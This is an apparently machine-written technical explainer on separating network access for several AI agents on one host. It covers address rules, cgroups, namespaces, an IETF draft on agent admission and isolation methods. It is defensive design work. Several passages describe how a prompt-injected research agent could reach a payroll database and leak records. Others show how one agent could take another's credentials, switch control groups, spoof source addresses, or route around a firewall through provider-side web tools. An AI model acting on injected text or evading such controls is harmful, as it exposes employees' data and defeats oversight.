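# Per-agent identity and address-based network controls when several AI agents share one host

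## What a network rule can see on a machine that runs several agents

Per-agent network control means deciding separately which other machines and services each AI agent on a host may reach. An AI agent here is a program that passes a task to a language model, carries out the actions the model requests, returns the results and repeats until the task ends. A host is one physical or virtual machine with its own operating system kernel, and organisations often run several agents on the same host. They usually limit what a host can reach with a firewall, which works mostly with address rules. These rules allow or block traffic by IP address, with or without a port number. Agents on one host normally send from the same address, so an address rule treats them as a single sender, however different their jobs are.

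Suppose a company runs three agents on one Linux host with the address 192.0.2.10. Agent A writes software and needs the company's code server. Agent B handles payroll and needs the payroll database. Agent C does research and needs the public web. All three also need the model API, the network service that receives text for a language model and returns the reply. The firewall rule for 192.0.2.10 has to allow all four destinations, or at least one agent will break. Each agent can then reach destinations it doesn't need.

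### The path of one connection

Suppose agent B needs a salary record. One of its processes (running programs, each with its own memory) has to open a connection to the payroll database. If the process has only the database's name, it first looks up the address through DNS, the internet's directory of names. On many Linux systems, a shared local service sends that query, so the query comes from a different process than the one that requested the lookup.

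The process then asks the kernel for a socket, which is the kernel's object for one end of a network conversation. The socket has no destination yet, and nothing has left the machine. Next the process calls connect() with the destination, say 198.51.100.20, port 5432. The Linux man page *ip(7)* defines an IP socket address as an interface address combined with a 16-bit port number; the port separates the services and connections that share one address. A program that opens an outgoing connection rarely chooses its source port. The kernel picks a random free port, or a shared one that it can reuse, and takes the source address from the route the traffic will follow. On this host that address is 192.0.2.10 for all three agents.

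While connect() runs, the kernel has both the destination and the identity of the calling process, including its user account and control group (a kernel grouping of processes), and it can refuse the call at that point. The Linux man-pages' *connect(2)* lists errors for calls refused by a local firewall rule or by SELinux, a Linux access-control system whose policy might, for example, restrict a web proxy to the ports that web servers use. Research systems such as *ProcRoute* (2026) add their own checks to the same call and decide based on both the process and the destination.

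If the kernel lets the call through, a packet leaves with a source address, a destination address, a protocol number and two ports. The standard headers have no field for a process, a user account or a control group. If agent C had opened the connection to the payroll database, its first packet would have looked like B's in every respect that a firewall rule could use. The source port would probably differ, but the kernel chose it at random, so a firewall further along the path could not use it to identify the sender.

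When a connection uses TLS, the encryption protocol behind HTTPS, a firewall can also see which server the client wants, because the client's opening message normally names it in a readable field called the server name indication. Rescorla, Oku and colleagues (2026), in *TLS Encrypted Client Hello*, call this field perhaps the most sensitive information that the current version of TLS leaves unencrypted, and they specify an extension that lets clients encrypt it. An observer may still infer the name from unencrypted DNS queries or from the server's address, although many servers host a large number of domains behind a single address. The name lets a firewall separate two sites that share an address, but it describes only the destination. Agents A, B and C all send the same server name when they call the model API, and any key that might tell the provider which agent is calling is encrypted.

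*Breaking Ambient Trust* (Bajaber, Ji and Gao, 2026) argues that, with firewalls in general, any process on a permitted host inherits that host's access because the rules have no information about the process behind a connection. According to the paper, firewalls that inspect packet contents do little better, because encryption hides most of the information they would need and they still treat each host as one unit of trust.

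### What the kernel records about a process

The useful information exists only on the host. The kernel assigns each process a numeric process ID at creation and records the ID of the process that created it, called the parent process ID. Process IDs are a poor basis for a lasting rule because the kernel reuses the IDs of processes that have exited, and a program that crashes and restarts gets a new ID.

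The kernel identifies a user account by an integer, the user ID. Each process holds a user ID, which helps determine the files it may open and the processes it may signal. According to the Linux man-pages' *credentials(7)*, a child process inherits copies of its parent's user IDs, so whatever an agent starts runs under the agent's own account unless a privileged step changes it. User IDs can distinguish the agents only if the agents have different accounts. If a developer launches A, B and C from one login, all three have the same user ID.

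A control group, or cgroup, is a set of processes to which an administrator can attach rules. Control groups were first used to divide up processor time and memory. According to *Control Group v2* (Heo, 2015), the kernel's own documentation, every process belongs to exactly one control group in the current version of the system, and a new process starts in its parent's group. Anyone with access to the host can read a process's membership from /proc/PID/cgroup, where PID is the process number. Moving a process to another group does not move its existing children, so an administrator who wants all of agent B in one group has to put B's first process there before it starts any others.

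### What an agent is to the operating system

Linux has no built-in concept of an agent. An agent usually runs as a small, changing group of processes. The main one is the harness, the program that runs the language model's loop, starts its tools and opens its connections. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from 144 runs of software-engineering tasks by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, each in its own container. The harness was a single Node.js (a JavaScript runtime) process that used a steady 185 MB or so of memory. To carry out a tool call, a harness like this starts a child process, such as a compiler or a test runner, and collects its output. When the agent used the model Claude Haiku 4.5, shell commands took 80.6% of all tool time and calls to sub-agents took another 17.3%.

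Installing packages took roughly a tenth of the time spent in shell commands, and it usually involves downloading them. So the process that calls connect() is often a package manager or a download tool, two or three generations below the harness. Its name is little help in identifying which agent the traffic belongs to, because agents A and C may both run the same copy of the same download program within the same second. Ancestry, user account and control group can distinguish the two runs.

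A language model takes in text and produces text. It is not part of this process family and cannot call connect(). Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness sends the conversation to the model API along with a list of available tools. The model's reply may contain a structured request with a tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the tool, sends the result back in a new request, and repeats this until a reply contains no tool request. The harness or one of its children therefore opens every connection that results from the model's output, so network rules have to apply to those processes. This is also true when the model runs locally. Zheng and colleagues ran some of their tasks with a model on the same machine's graphics processor, and the harness and its children still carried out the actions.

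Tools that run on the provider's side are an exception, which matters for agent C. Anthropic executes web search and web fetch on its own infrastructure, and may run several searches before returning a reply, so the connections to the websites start from its machines. The company's firewall registers only the connection from 192.0.2.10 to the model API, so a rule that bars the host from the public web does not stop an agent from reading it this way. The application controls this access by choosing which tools to enable in its request to the model API.

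Tools may also run in separate programs called tool servers. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, defines two standard ways to reach one: standard input and output, or HTTP. For the first, the protocol's *stdio* (2026) specifies that the client (here the harness) launches the server as a child process and exchanges messages with it through those streams. These messages never travel over the network. The server can open its own connections, though, and it initially inherits the harness's user account and control group. If it exits unexpectedly, the client should restart it, which gives it a new process ID. A tool server that uses HTTP may run anywhere, including on the same host, and may serve several agents at once. If it opens a connection for agent B, the kernel records the connection as the tool server's.

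An agent instance is one running copy of an agent, as distinct from its software, its model or its owner. An instance can delegate part of its task to a new instance, called a sub-agent, which can run as its own process or as another loop inside the harness that created it. Even unrelated agents can share a process. OpenClawBot's *Multi-Agent Routing*, part of the documentation for the agent program OpenClaw, covers a set-up in which several agents run in one process, each with its own files, credentials and conversation history. If A, B and C ran like that, connections opened by the process itself would have the same process ID, account and control group, and the kernel could not distinguish the agents' connections any better than the firewall can.

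Sharma and Shah (2026), in *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)*, call treating an agent as a process "workable but incomplete", partly because the process may restart or move to another machine while the agent's identity persists. For network control, this approach is workable if each agent is given its own process.

### Boundaries on the host and beyond it

Linux offers stronger divisions than an account or a control group. A network namespace is a separate set of network interfaces, addresses, routes and firewall rules that the kernel gives to a group of processes. According to the Linux man page *network_namespaces(7)*, a physical network device can be in only one namespace at a time. Processes in another namespace typically reach it through a pair of virtual devices that carries traffic between the two namespaces. A container is a group of processes that share the host's kernel but run in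 their own namespaces and control groups, usually with a private set of files. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it is a separate host.

Running each agent in its own container gives it its own address, though often only a private one. Container software commonly replaces the source address of outgoing packets with the host's, so a firewall elsewhere on the network receives all the agents' traffic from one address, such as 192.0.2.10.

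A proxy is a program that accepts a connection from a client and opens a second connection on the client's behalf. A forward proxy handles outgoing traffic, and a reverse proxy handles incoming requests. In a design that the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) published in 2026, one copy of the web server NGINX serves as both the forward and the reverse proxy for an OpenClaw agent, and packet-filter rules drop all other outgoing traffic. A gateway is a shared entry point that receives requests for several services and passes each one to the right place. An organisation may put one in front of its model providers. The two terms overlap, and many products do both jobs. In both cases the destination receives a connection from the intermediary, so the original sender's identity is lost unless the intermediary passes it on.

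### Identifying, authenticating, attesting and authorising

Access control distinguishes between identifying, authenticating, attesting and authorising an agent. Identifying an agent means giving it a name or number, such as agent B. Authenticating it means checking proof of that identity, for example by asking it to sign a random message with a private key that only B should hold. Attesting it means checking evidence about the running program from the kernel, platform or hardware, such as which executable it is, which account it runs under and which machine it runs on. Authorising it means deciding what it may do, for example letting B but not C reach the payroll database. A principal is a user, application or agent instance to which an administrator gives such a permission.

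Authentication, attestation and authorisation are separate checks, and one can succeed while another fails. If agent C gets a copy of agent B's private key, it will pass authentication as B, and only attestation, which checks the program presenting the key, would catch it. B may also be the correct program with a genuine key and still act on a malicious instruction in a document it has read. Neither authentication nor attestation helps then, but narrow authorisation limits the damage B can do. The Model Context Protocol has an optional field in which a client can state its identity with each request, but this statement alone doesn't prove that identity.

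An address rule authorises traffic by its source address, without authenticating the sender. The address is a reasonable identifier for the host, but it doesn't distinguish between the agents running on it. The kernel's records are better evidence, because an ordinary process cannot assign itself another account's user ID. However, an attacker who controls the kernel can make any process on the host look like agent B.

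## Why address rules are too coarse, and what has to replace them

The firewall rule for 192.0.2.10 lets all three agents reach all four destinations, which makes 12 agent-destination pairs. The agents need only 6 of them, because each needs the model API and one destination of its own.

| | Code server | Payroll database | Public web | Model API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A (software) | needed | excess | excess | needed |
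| Agent B (payroll) | excess | needed | excess | needed |
| Agent C (research) | excess | excess | needed | needed |

Some of the six excess pairs are much more dangerous than others. Agent C reads web pages that anyone can write, and a page may contain text that the model treats as an instruction. If that happens, C can open a connection to the payroll database. The database still requires a password, but if the three agents run under one user account, C can probably read the file where B keeps it. C can then send the salary records out through the web access it needs for its ordinary work. B's access to the web is a risk too, because a malicious document could mislead B into sending the records out directly.

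The same rule makes it hard to stop one agent. If the company notices C probing the payroll database, it can block 192.0.2.10 from that database, but then B can't do its job and C can still use everything else. Or it can block the host entirely, which stops C but also cuts off the 4 pairs that A and B need.

### Counting the excess in general

Let n be the number of agents on the host, let D₁ to Dₙ be the sets of destinations they need, and let U be the union of those sets. An address rule that breaks nothing allows n × |U| pairs, where |U| is the number of destinations in U. So:

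excess = n × |U| − (|D₁| + |D₂| + … + |Dₙ|)

For the three agents, the excess is 3 × 4 − (2 + 2 + 2) = 6. It is zero only if every agent needs the same destinations, and in that case an address rule is as good as any other.

If ten agents share 2 destinations and each needs 3 private ones, the union has 2 + 10 × 3 = 32 destinations, so the rule allows 320 agent-destination pairs. The agents need 50, so the other 270, or 84%, are excess. For n agents with p private destinations each, the excess is n × (n − 1) × p, regardless of how many destinations they share. It grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Twenty such agents would need 100 pairs, and the rule would allow 1,140 more.

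Where agents are placed therefore matters even before anyone installs new controls. Splitting the ten agents evenly across two hosts cuts the excess from 270 to 120. In the small example, moving C to its own host cuts the excess from 6 to 2, and the firewall can then block C's address from the payroll database without affecting B. Either change requires running another machine.

A destination that k of the n agents need adds n − k excess pairs, so the model API adds none and the payroll database adds two. Finer control is most worthwhile for sensitive destinations that few agents use.

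The count understates the problem in some ways. It treats the whole public web as one destination, and it leaves out programs on the host that aren't agents, although the address rule gives them the same access. It also measures only what an agent can reach. B needs the payroll database, and the count of pairs is the same whether B reads one salary or all of them.

### Shared addresses, shared gateways and shared hosts

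So far each destination address has belonged to one service, but on the public internet many services often share an address. Measurements from Spain give an idea of the scale. Since February 2025, Spanish internet providers have blocked addresses linked to pirate streams during matches in LALIGA, the country's top football league. OONI, a nonprofit that measures internet censorship, covers the first five months of 2026 in *Collateral Damage of IP-Based Blocking During LALIGA Football Streaming in Spain*. It compared connection attempts from Spain with attempts from a control machine in Frankfurt and looked up the addresses of 9.2 million popular domains. During most match broadcasts, blocks on 4 to 20 addresses within an hour affected more than 400,000 domains. A single address belonging to the website host Squarespace accounted for 18,592 domains. The domain lookups began only in May, so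 OONI estimated the effect of earlier blocks from the first set of results.

Allow rules are also too coarse. If the company's code server sat behind an address like Squarespace's, a rule that let agent A reach it would also let all three agents reach thousands of unrelated sites, and an attacker could be running one of those sites.

Agents on different hosts can also share an address when their traffic passes through the same gateway. Internet providers similarly put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. *One IP address, many users*, by Giotsas and Fayed, describes how Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, trained a classifier to recognise such addresses. The median share of requests that Cloudflare's systems labelled as automated was almost the same for shared addresses (4.8%) and others (4.7%), yet Cloudflare's customers limited the request rate of the shared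 addresses three times as often. These figures describe households and phones, so they don't carry over to agents, but agents behind one gateway can be affected in the same way. If agent C fetches pages too quickly through the company's gateway, a website may throttle the gateway's address and slow down every other agent behind it. A supplier that accepts connections only from the gateway's address also accepts them from all of those agents.

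Network policies in Kubernetes, a system for running containers on many machines, seem to avoid the problem. Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and each pod normally has its own address. An administrator can write a policy for all pods with a certain label, such as "payroll", without mentioning any address. *Network Policies*, in the Kubernetes 1.36 documentation, recommends address ranges only for destinations outside the cluster (the group of machines that Kubernetes manages), because pod addresses are "ephemeral and unpredictable".

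The exception is a setting called hostNetwork, which makes a pod use its host's network and address. According to the documentation, the effect of a network policy on such a pod is undefined, but it should be one of two things. If the network plugin, which enforces the policies, can distinguish the pod's traffic, it applies the policy as usual. More commonly it can't, so it ignores the pod when matching labels and treats the pod's traffic like any other traffic from the host.

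Suppose agent C runs in a hostNetwork pod and a policy bars that pod from the payroll database. With the common type of plugin, C can still connect even though the policy appears when the administrator lists it. This may go unnoticed because the policy format has no way to log allowed or refused connections. A policy on the database can also fail to stop C. A pod always accepts connections from its own host, even if its policy refuses all other incoming traffic. If the database ran in a pod on C's host, its policy would let C in because C's connections would count as the host's.

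According to *Host Policies*, Cilium, a common network plugin, has a separate type of rule that covers hostNetwork pods but applies to the host's entire network namespace. An administrator who relies on these rules again has one set of permissions for everything that uses the host's network.

Firewall rules can also outlast the agents they were written for. An orchestration program may start an agent for one task and end it minutes later, while the host stays connected for days and its rules may stay in place for years. If an administrator opens a destination for this week's agent, next week's agents can reach it too. On a busy host, U gradually becomes everything any agent has needed since someone last cleaned up the rules.

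### The proposal to admit agents one at a time

*Use Cases and Requirements for Network Admission of AI Agent Instances* (Shang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this mismatch and four other situations in which a network needs to know which agent instance is connecting. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's core technical standards. Individuals can submit drafts, and this one has no IETF endorsement. Three of its authors work at Huawei, which sells network equipment, and two at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. The latest version, 01, dates from 6 July 2026 and expires on 7 January 2027. Shang and colleagues also filed slides with ANIMA, an IETF working group, for the July 2026 meeting in Vienna, but that doesn't mean the group has adopted the draft.

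The draft is useful because it states the problem carefully, but it defines no protocol and reports no implementation or measurements, so it provides no evidence that per-agent admission works.

Network admission already exists for devices. A laptop that joins a company's Wi-Fi often has to prove its identity, or its user's, before the network will carry its traffic. The network ties the result to the laptop's port, wireless connection or address, so every program on the laptop gets the same access. One of the draft's five use cases is an employee's device that runs approved agents next to one that the employee downloaded, and the downloaded agent gets the same access as the others. Another use case is an agent that, for one task, reads an internal knowledge base, calls an outside model and uses a web service. Some of those services may be too old to check an agent's identity.

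The draft also covers agents behind a shared gateway, which may send requests from several of them over one connection. The outside service can authenticate the gateway, but it can't tell from that which agent caused a request. The fourth case is short-lived agents, and the last is a group of agents working together, such as a planning agent that calls a retrieval agent, which calls a data-analysis agent. The company may want to permit only those links. If all three agents run on one host, their traffic to each other normally never leaves the machine, so a firewall elsewhere can't block it.

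Shang and colleagues argue that having each service check which agent is logging in is necessary, but that it happens too late and covers too few services. An agent needs a network path to a service before it can log in. In the example, C would have an open connection to the payroll database before it had to present any credentials, and it could look for other open ports, guess passwords or exploit a flaw in the login code. Each service would also have to understand agent credentials and apply a consistent policy, which Shang and colleagues consider unrealistic for old systems, third parties and services that don't use HTTP. The result of a login also stays with the service, so switches and gateways can't act on it.

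The point about lateness is hard to dispute. The point about coverage is weaker for services the company owns, because the company can put a proxy that checks agent credentials in front of an old database without changing the database. But C could connect to the database directly unless a network rule forces it through the proxy, so this solution also depends on network control.

To let the network tell the agents apart, the draft proposes an agent binding, a time-limited link between an authenticated agent instance and its traffic. In the example, agent B would start with access only to the services it needs for admission, then prove that it holds a private key belonging to this particular run of B. A network admission function would check the proof, the credential, any evidence about B's runtime environment, and the company's policy. If these checks passed, it would install the binding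 at an enforcement point, such as a switch or gateway. The binding would connect B to something that the network controls and no other local process can use, for example a virtual network port or a tunnel. The enforcement point would then apply B's permissions to all traffic arriving through it.

The security of this arrangement depends on every step between the key and the port, including some that happen on the host. According to the paper, the main failure to guard against is a false association, in which the network attributes one program's traffic to another, authenticated agent. Better switches won't prevent this if C can send traffic through B's port.

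*Agentic Communication Networks* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists information that a packet's source and destination don't provide, including whom the agent is acting for, its task and its intent. The paper proposes that agents expose some of this in a controlled form, without opening their private content to the network. Keeping C away from payroll requires far less, because the enforcement point only has to detect that the traffic isn't B's. A statement of intent would also have to come from the agent or its harness, and an agent misled by a malicious web page may misstate its intent.

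### A checklist for per-agent control

The draft's requirements fall under six headings and are general enough to use as a checklist for any per-agent control. Here they are, applied to the example host.

1. Authenticate the instance. Each running agent has to prove that it holds a cryptographic key or something equivalent, and the proof must be fresh so that nobody can replay an old one. Authenticating the user, the host, the software image or the orchestration platform doesn't count as authenticating every agent there. Process names, source ports and unprotected identity headers aren't enough either. If the only proof that traffic comes from B is that it comes from 192.0.2.10, the control fails here.

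2. Bind the identity to traffic. The control must specify which traffic belongs to the authenticated agent, and it must prevent other local processes from reusing the link. A source address can serve this purpose only if the network enforces who owns it and blocks forged addresses, which is one reason to consider giving each agent its own. A good test is to have C try to send traffic as B.

3. Preserve attribution through gateways. A gateway that serves several agents must authenticate each one or receive authenticated information about it. It must also keep their credentials and permissions separate. If it reuses one outgoing connection for several agents, it has to keep track of which agent made each request. To pass the agent's identity on to an outside service, it needs a protected method, such as a signed statement.

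4. Limit the lifetime and revoke. Before admission, an agent should be able to reach only what it needs to complete admission. Every binding must expire. A restarted, copied or migrated agent must not inherit the old binding unless it can prove continuity. The control must also remove a binding promptly when, for instance, the agent ends or someone revokes its credential. The draft doesn't define "promptly", so an organisation has to choose its own limit and measure against it.

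5. Prevent bypass. Agents must have no other route around the enforcement point, such as a second network interface or an unprotected gateway. Web tools that run on the model provider's servers are such a route, so they deserve a check under this heading. Admission also mustn't give an agent everything its user can reach, or unlimited rights within a service that it may connect to.

6. Keep records with privacy. The system should record the agent instance, the credential it checked, the network port or tunnel it assigned, and each change to the binding. Evidence about the agent's runtime must relate to the same key and the same admission. Organisations should collect and keep as little personal information as they can, and prefer short-lived or local identifiers where these are suitable.

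A stable identifier lets an investigator follow one agent over months, but it also lets others track the agent and possibly the person it works for. A practical compromise is for the company to give outside services short-lived identifiers and keep an internal list that matches them to agents, with limited access and a deletion date.

An address rule for 192.0.2.10 fails the first four items. It does well on the fifth, as long as all of the host's traffic passes through the firewall. Its logs help little with the sixth because they record the host and not the agent.

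### What address rules are still good for

Address rules have practical advantages that are hard to match with finer controls. Most organisations already have a firewall that supports them, and one rule covers a whole host without any keys, certificates or extra software on it. They work for every protocol that runs over IP, because every IP packet carries a source and a destination address. Newer mechanisms often cover fewer protocols. Kubernetes guarantees its network policies only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, which carry most application traffic. How the policies treat ICMP, the protocol behind ping, depends on the network plugin.

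Address rules also work without the cooperation of the software they restrict. A package manager that ignores its proxy settings still sends packets with a destination address, and so does malware. And a firewall on a separate device keeps working if an attacker takes over the host's kernel, whereas controls that rely on that kernel to distinguish the agents may fail.

US government guidance supports keeping address rules as one layer among several. In its 2023 security model for applications made of many small services, NIST, the US standards agency, calls rules based on addresses and network boundaries insufficient and says organisations must add policies based on the identity of users and services. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gives similar advice on microsegmentation, the division of a network into small zones with their own access rules.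 It recommends access rules that consider more than the address, such as information about the connection and its context, and presents microsegmentation as an addition to existing protections. Neither document was written with AI agents in mind, but the reasoning applies to any host with several tenants.

An address rule that allows the union of what the agents need is a poor main control, but it limits the damage if a per-agent rule fails. When every connection must pass both rules and both work, the three agents have only the 6 agent-service pairs they need. If the per-agent rule fails, the address rule still limits them to 12. Without an address rule, the same failure could expose every service the host can reach. If the company had 500 internal services, that could mean 1,500 pairs from those services alone.

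The firewall should refuse every destination that the address rule doesn't list. The list should be the union of the agents' current permissions, which a script can generate. Any listed destination that no current agent needs is left over from an old task, and the company can remove it.

In this example, the outer layer limits how far an intruder can spread inside the company but does little to stop salary records from leaving. Because C needs the public web, its address rule must let the host connect to almost any outside address, and A and B can use that access too. Moving C to another host would let the rule block A and B from those addresses. So would sending all web traffic through a proxy that checks which agent sent each request, since the host would then need access only to the proxy.

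Homes have a similar problem, because a voice assistant, a smart-home hub and an agent on a laptop may all reach the internet through one subscriber line. Shang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Campus Agent Identification and Scope-Down Access Control*, suggest that the home router or the broadband provider could apply "coarse but useful" limits to selected agents, such as permitted types of destination or time limits. These limits would be finer than an address rule because the home router would first have to identify the agent's traffic. They warn that identifying agents could also reveal a household's behaviour to the provider, and they recommend sharing only broad categories or enforcing the limits in the home where possible.

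An organisation can replace its address rules gradually. CISA recommends working in phases: choosing the resources to protect, finding out what depends on them, deciding on a policy and then deploying it. On the example host, the payroll database is the natural place to start, because it is the most sensitive destination and only B needs it. A rule that allows B and blocks A and C removes two of the six excess pairs, including the one that exposes payroll to the agent that reads untrusted web pages.

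## Deciding what counts as one agent and separating it on the host

A rule that lets agent B reach the payroll database needs a definition of B. B could mean the owning department, the program, one running copy of the program, one job that copy is doing, or a sub-agent handling part of that job. The company can't separately permit, log or stop anything smaller than the unit it picks, so it has to choose before changing the host.

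### Choosing the unit

| Unit | What the company can permit | What the log can show | What the company can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Whatever any of the owner's agents needs | Who is responsible | All of the owner's agents |
| Agent software | Whatever the program needs in any of its jobs | Which program acted | Every running copy |
| Instance | What one copy needs | Which copy acted | One copy |
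| Task | What one job needs, until it ends | Which job an action belonged to | The rights for that job |
| Sub-agent | What one part of a job needs | Which part acted | That part, while the rest continues |

Identifying agents by their owner is easiest because companies already have accounts for their staff. But if a developer starts an agent from her own login, administrators can't tell her actions from the agent's in the log. In November 2025 Microsoft introduced an Agent ID for Windows, separate from the user's ID, so that administrators can audit what the agent did. The owner's account is more useful as an upper limit on the agent's rights. Under one of Microsoft's (2025) principles for agents on Windows, an agent must not have more rights than the user who started it.

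Choosing the software as the unit suits security reviews, because a reviewer can examine a program once and approve it for everyone. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent into a model, a harness and a scaffold, the extra software that gives the model its tools, memory and services. But a team can switch models or add a tool that sends email without changing the harness, so an approval should name all three parts, and the team should ask for a new one when any part changes.

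Suppose the company runs two copies of agent B at once. One reads the payroll database and prepares payslips, and the other sends payment files to the bank. Both need the model API. If they share an identity, it must cover all three destinations. The formula for address rules gives an excess of 2 × 3 − (2 + 2) = 2, because the payslip copy can reach the bank and the payment copy can reach the database. If the payslip copy misbehaves, revoking the shared identity also stops the payments. Two runs of the same program therefore need separate identities whenever their permissions differ.

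If ten copies of an agent do the same work, an administrator can write one set of permissions for all ten. Each copy still needs its own identifier so that the company can tell from the log which copy contacted an unusual address and stop only that copy.

An instance may also do many jobs. If B prepares payslips at nine, sends payments at ten and keeps the rights for both, it has the same excess rights as the shared identity. Microsoft's principles call for privileges that are "granular, specific and time bound". The simplest way to get them is to start a new instance for each task that needs different permissions, so that the rights end when the instance does. However, the new instance starts without the old one's conversation. Starting new instances also works poorly for a general assistant, whose user may ask for anything next, so the system has to add and remove rights while that agent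 runs.

The units can also be combined. An instance should get only the rights that its owner, its software and its task all allow:

rights of the instance = owner's rights ∩ software's rights ∩ task's rights

Suppose a payroll clerk is allowed to use the payroll database, the personnel files and the model API. The company has approved the agent software for the payroll database, the bank and the model API, and the task calls for those same three. The instance gets the payroll database and the model API. It doesn't get the bank, because the clerk has no access to it, or the personnel files, because the software isn't approved for them.

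### Why an identity is only as strong as the separation

Giving agents separate names achieves little if they can take each other's credentials. If A, B and C run from one Linux login, C can generally open any file that B can, including B's private key. Making the file readable only by its owner doesn't help, because all three agents run as that owner. C can also end B's process or read the environment variables it started with, where many programs keep their API keys. On some systems C can attach a debugger and read B's memory, although several Linux distributions restrict this by default.

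Even without an attack, a coding agent that searches the home directory for a configuration file may come across another agent's token.

Windows has the same weakness. According to ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*, a program normally inherits the rights of the account that started it, and any PowerShell or Python process that an agent launches can use those rights too. No matter how the company issues B's credentials, they protect B only if the other agents can't read them.

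### Ways to separate agents on one host

The most direct method is to give each agent its own user account and start its harness under that account. The kernel then blocks C's access to B's private files, and a rule on the host can distinguish their connections by user ID. Accounts use almost no memory, but they make it harder to share files. A developer who edits the same code as agent A needs group permissions that work for both. An ordinary process can't change its account, so the company also needs a small privileged launcher, which must not let the agent choose its account. C can usually still reach B's files if it has common conveniences such as administrator commands without a password or control of Docker (a widely used container program).

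Android, which runs on the Linux kernel, has used this method for apps since its early versions. When a user installs an app, Android gives it its own user ID and runs it in its own process, so other apps can't read its private files by default. For years, developers could ask for two of their own apps to share a user ID, and Android treated the pair as one app when checking permissions, but it deprecated that option in version 10. Android is a limited precedent because it separates apps rather than running copies of the same app. A phone rarely runs two copies of one app that need different permissions, whereas the company's host runs two such copies of agent B.

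Creating an account for every instance solves that, but Linux can give a deleted account's user ID to a new account. Any files the old agent left behind then belong to the new agent.

Control groups are a simpler way to tell instances apart. The administrator can use one account for each set of permissions and one control group for each run. The groups don't protect files, though, so two copies of B with the same account and different groups can still read each other's keys. The administrator also has to prevent agents from moving between groups. Many Linux systems let a logged-in user manage the groups below their own session, so if the three agents run there under one account, C can move itself into B's group and come under B's rules.

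A network namespace separates the agents' networking but not their files or accounts. An agent in its own namespace can't reach services that listen only on the host's loopback address, 127.0.0.1, such as a language model running locally. The administrator has to open a path to each service the agent needs.

A container separates files, processes and networking, but what it protects depends on who started it. If a user starts B in a container without using administrator rights, that user's processes outside the container can usually enter it. The container then protects the user's files from B, but it doesn't protect B from an agent C that runs outside it under the same login. C needs a container too, or the two agents need different accounts.

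Containers on one host also share its kernel, so an agent that exploits a kernel flaw can escape its container and reach the others. The tutorial site Adam the Automator compares ways to reduce this risk, including gVisor, which intercepts a container's requests to the kernel and handles them in a separate program, and Kata Containers, which runs each container in a virtual machine with its own kernel.

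A micro-VM is a virtual machine with a small system image, so it takes fewer resources to run than a full one. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends micro-VMs for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted outside code. On the example host, B processes sensitive data, and A runs untrusted code because it installs packages that strangers wrote. I would move A to a micro-VM first, because package code is the most likely source of a kernel attack and moving A protects both B and C.

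The most complete form of separation is to give each agent its own machine. TechRadar's *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities* describes a service that gives an agent a managed Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, with its own identity and permissions.

| Method | What it separates | What the agents still share | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| User account | Private files, credentials, control of processes | Kernel, network address, files open to every account | File sharing, a privileged launcher |
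| Control group | Nothing by itself, but it labels processes for rules | Files, network address, kernel | Keeping agents from changing groups |
| Network namespace | Interfaces, addresses, routes | Files, accounts, kernel | Routing, lost access to local services |
| Container | Files, process list, network | Kernel | Images, control over who can enter |
| Micro-VM | Kernel and everything above it | Hardware and the software that runs the virtual machines | Memory, start-up time, management |
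| Own machine | Everything on the host | Gateways and outside services | Price, administration |

These methods work best together. For the three example agents, a reasonable minimum is a separate account and network namespace for each agent and, for each run, a control group that only the administrator can change.

### Giving every agent its own address

A defender of address rules can reply that the rules are fine and that agents should not share an address. If A, B and C send from 192.0.2.11, 192.0.2.12 and 192.0.2.13, the existing firewall can allow each agent exactly the destinations it needs, and the excess falls from 6 to 0. The company also keeps the practical advantages of address rules. For a few long-lived agents behind a good firewall, separate addresses may be enough.

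An address-based rule for agent B works only if no other agent can send from B's address. Adding an address for each agent to the host's network interface doesn't prevent this, because a Linux program can choose any of the host's addresses as its source by calling bind() before connect(), without special rights. Agent C could therefore use B's address. Each agent needs its own network namespace or virtual machine, without the right to reconfigure its interface or build raw packets. Docker grants containers the right to build raw packets by default, so the administrator has to remove it. The host should also drop any packet that leaves an agent's interface with a source address other than that agent's.

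Forging an address is harder with TCP, because the replies go to the real owner and the sender needs them to complete the connection. But if B and C share a virtual network, C may be able to redirect replies meant for B to itself by falsely answering the queries that machines use to find each other. The filter that blocks forged packets on each interface should therefore block these false answers too.

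The firewall also has to receive each agent's address unchanged, so the administrator has to stop container software from replacing it and route the agents' addresses through the company's network. IPv4 addresses may be scarce, especially if outside suppliers need to recognise each agent. IPv6 removes the shortage, because a standard subnet has 2⁶⁴ addresses. With either version, a proxy on the path hides the agent's address from the destination.

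Finally, no new agent should get an old address while the previous owner's rules still apply. If the host hands out the address that has been free longest, an address stays unused for about F/s minutes, where F is the average number of free addresses and s is the number of agents started each minute. At two starts a minute, that is 115 minutes with 230 free addresses and 3 minutes with 6. If the firewall takes five minutes to remove old rules, a new research agent in the smaller pool could inherit the previous agent's access to the payroll database. Some addresses can be reused sooner than average, and a system that always hands out the lowest free address may reuse one within seconds, however large the pool. It is safer to remove the rules, close any open connections and only then release the address. With IPv6, the company can avoid reusing addresses.

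Even when all these conditions hold, an address identifies an interface and can't show which program is using it. If an intruder replaces B's program, the firewall will treat the replacement as B. A tool server that works for several agents sends from its own address, so that address doesn't identify the agent behind a request. Investigators also need a record of which agent held each address and when, or the firewall's logs will be hard to interpret a month later.

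Some container systems make it difficult to tell agents apart by container address. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft gibt WSL Containers für Windows frei* reports that the new network design in WSL Containers, which runs Linux containers on Windows, handles container traffic through processes that belong to the Windows user. This should help with company VPNs and firewalls, but traffic from two agents in such containers would probably look like one user's traffic on the network. Anyone planning to rely on an address per container should check which addresses appear on traffic leaving the machine.

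### What Windows does

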